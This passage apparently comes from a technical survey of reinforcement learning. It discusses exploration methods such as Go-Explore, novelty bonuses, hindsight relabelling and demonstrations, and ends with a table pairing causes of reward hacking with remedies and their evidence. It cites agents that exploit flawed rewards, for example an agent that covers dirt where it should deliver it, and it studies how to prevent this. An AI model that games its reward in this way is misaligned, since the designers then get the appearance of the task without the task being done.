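An agent can also explore from states it has already reached, without having to find them again by chance. The algorithm Go-Explore keeps an archive of these states, returns to one and explores from there. In the earlier example, an agent choosing among four directions at random reaches a goal ten steps away about once in a million runs. If it could always return to the farthest point it had reached on the route and try one random move, it would need about four tries per step, or 40 in all. The agent doesn't know which point that is, but even if it picked at random from an archive of 100 states, it would need only about 4,000 tries.

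In a simulator the designer can restore a saved state, but a real robot has to find its own way back to it. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a manual version of the idea for a robot arm that had to lift a box to a point in the air. They recorded a single state in which the arm already held the box and began half of the training runs from it. At first they couldn't train any policy for this task without that state. They later managed without it by placing the goal sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, so that the arm could succeed at the easier version first.

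Novelty methods reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom seen. This can draw an agent out of a dead end, since the dead end soon stops being new. It needn't create a loop, as long as the bonus fades. Suppose the bonus for entering cell A in the nine-cell maze is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of visits so far, including the current one. From the seventh visit on, the bonus is below 0.19, so finishing earns more reward than shuttling. But an agent can still get stuck at a place that keeps looking new, like the flowers and moving water in *Pokémon Red*.

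Curiosity got Trott and colleagues' simulated ant around the wall in only two of five runs. Novelty methods have since borrowed from hindsight relabelling. *SUN* (2026) uses it because, early in training, an agent sent to unfamiliar states seldom reaches them, so without relabelling it would have to learn almost entirely from failures.

Demonstrations help most directly, provided that someone can already do the task. They put examples of reward into the agent's training data before the agent has found any itself. Osei's demonstrations were overwritten, which suggests that an agent may need to keep seeing them. In that room, covering dirt took one action and delivering it took a long sequence, so an agent learning only from its own experience kept finding the exploit first.

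### Matching the remedy to the cause

Potential-based shaping, the paired runs of Trott and colleagues and minimax-regret training belong in the same scheme.

| Cause | Remedy | What it assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Early stopping | A limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | Prevented every drop in small environments; lost 10 to 44% of reward |
| Flawed reward | Penalty on occupancy | A base policy worth staying close to | Beat penalties on action probabilities in four environments |
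| Flawed reward | Reward repair | A judge who can compare whole runs | Matched or beat the alternatives in four environments, with simulated judges |
| Flawed reward | Penalty on exploits | The designer knows the exploits | Two units delivered instead of none, in an unequal comparison |
| Flawed reward | Discounting by disagreement | Bad rewards cause disagreement | Far fewer trap visits; unclear whether the agent reached the goal |
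| Exploitable bonus | Potential-based shaping | The base reward is right | Proof |
| Reward never found | Hindsight relabelling | One can tell which goal a state achieves | Solved 50 switches instead of 13 |
| Reward never found | Starting from promising states | The agent can get back to them | At first, the only way to train an arm to lift a box |
| Dead end near the goal | Paired runs | Control over how runs start | Found the goal in all five runs in two mazes |
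| Wrong goal in new conditions | Minimax-regret training | The adversary can produce revealing levels | Succeeded with 1% revealing levels where ordinary training needed about 10% |
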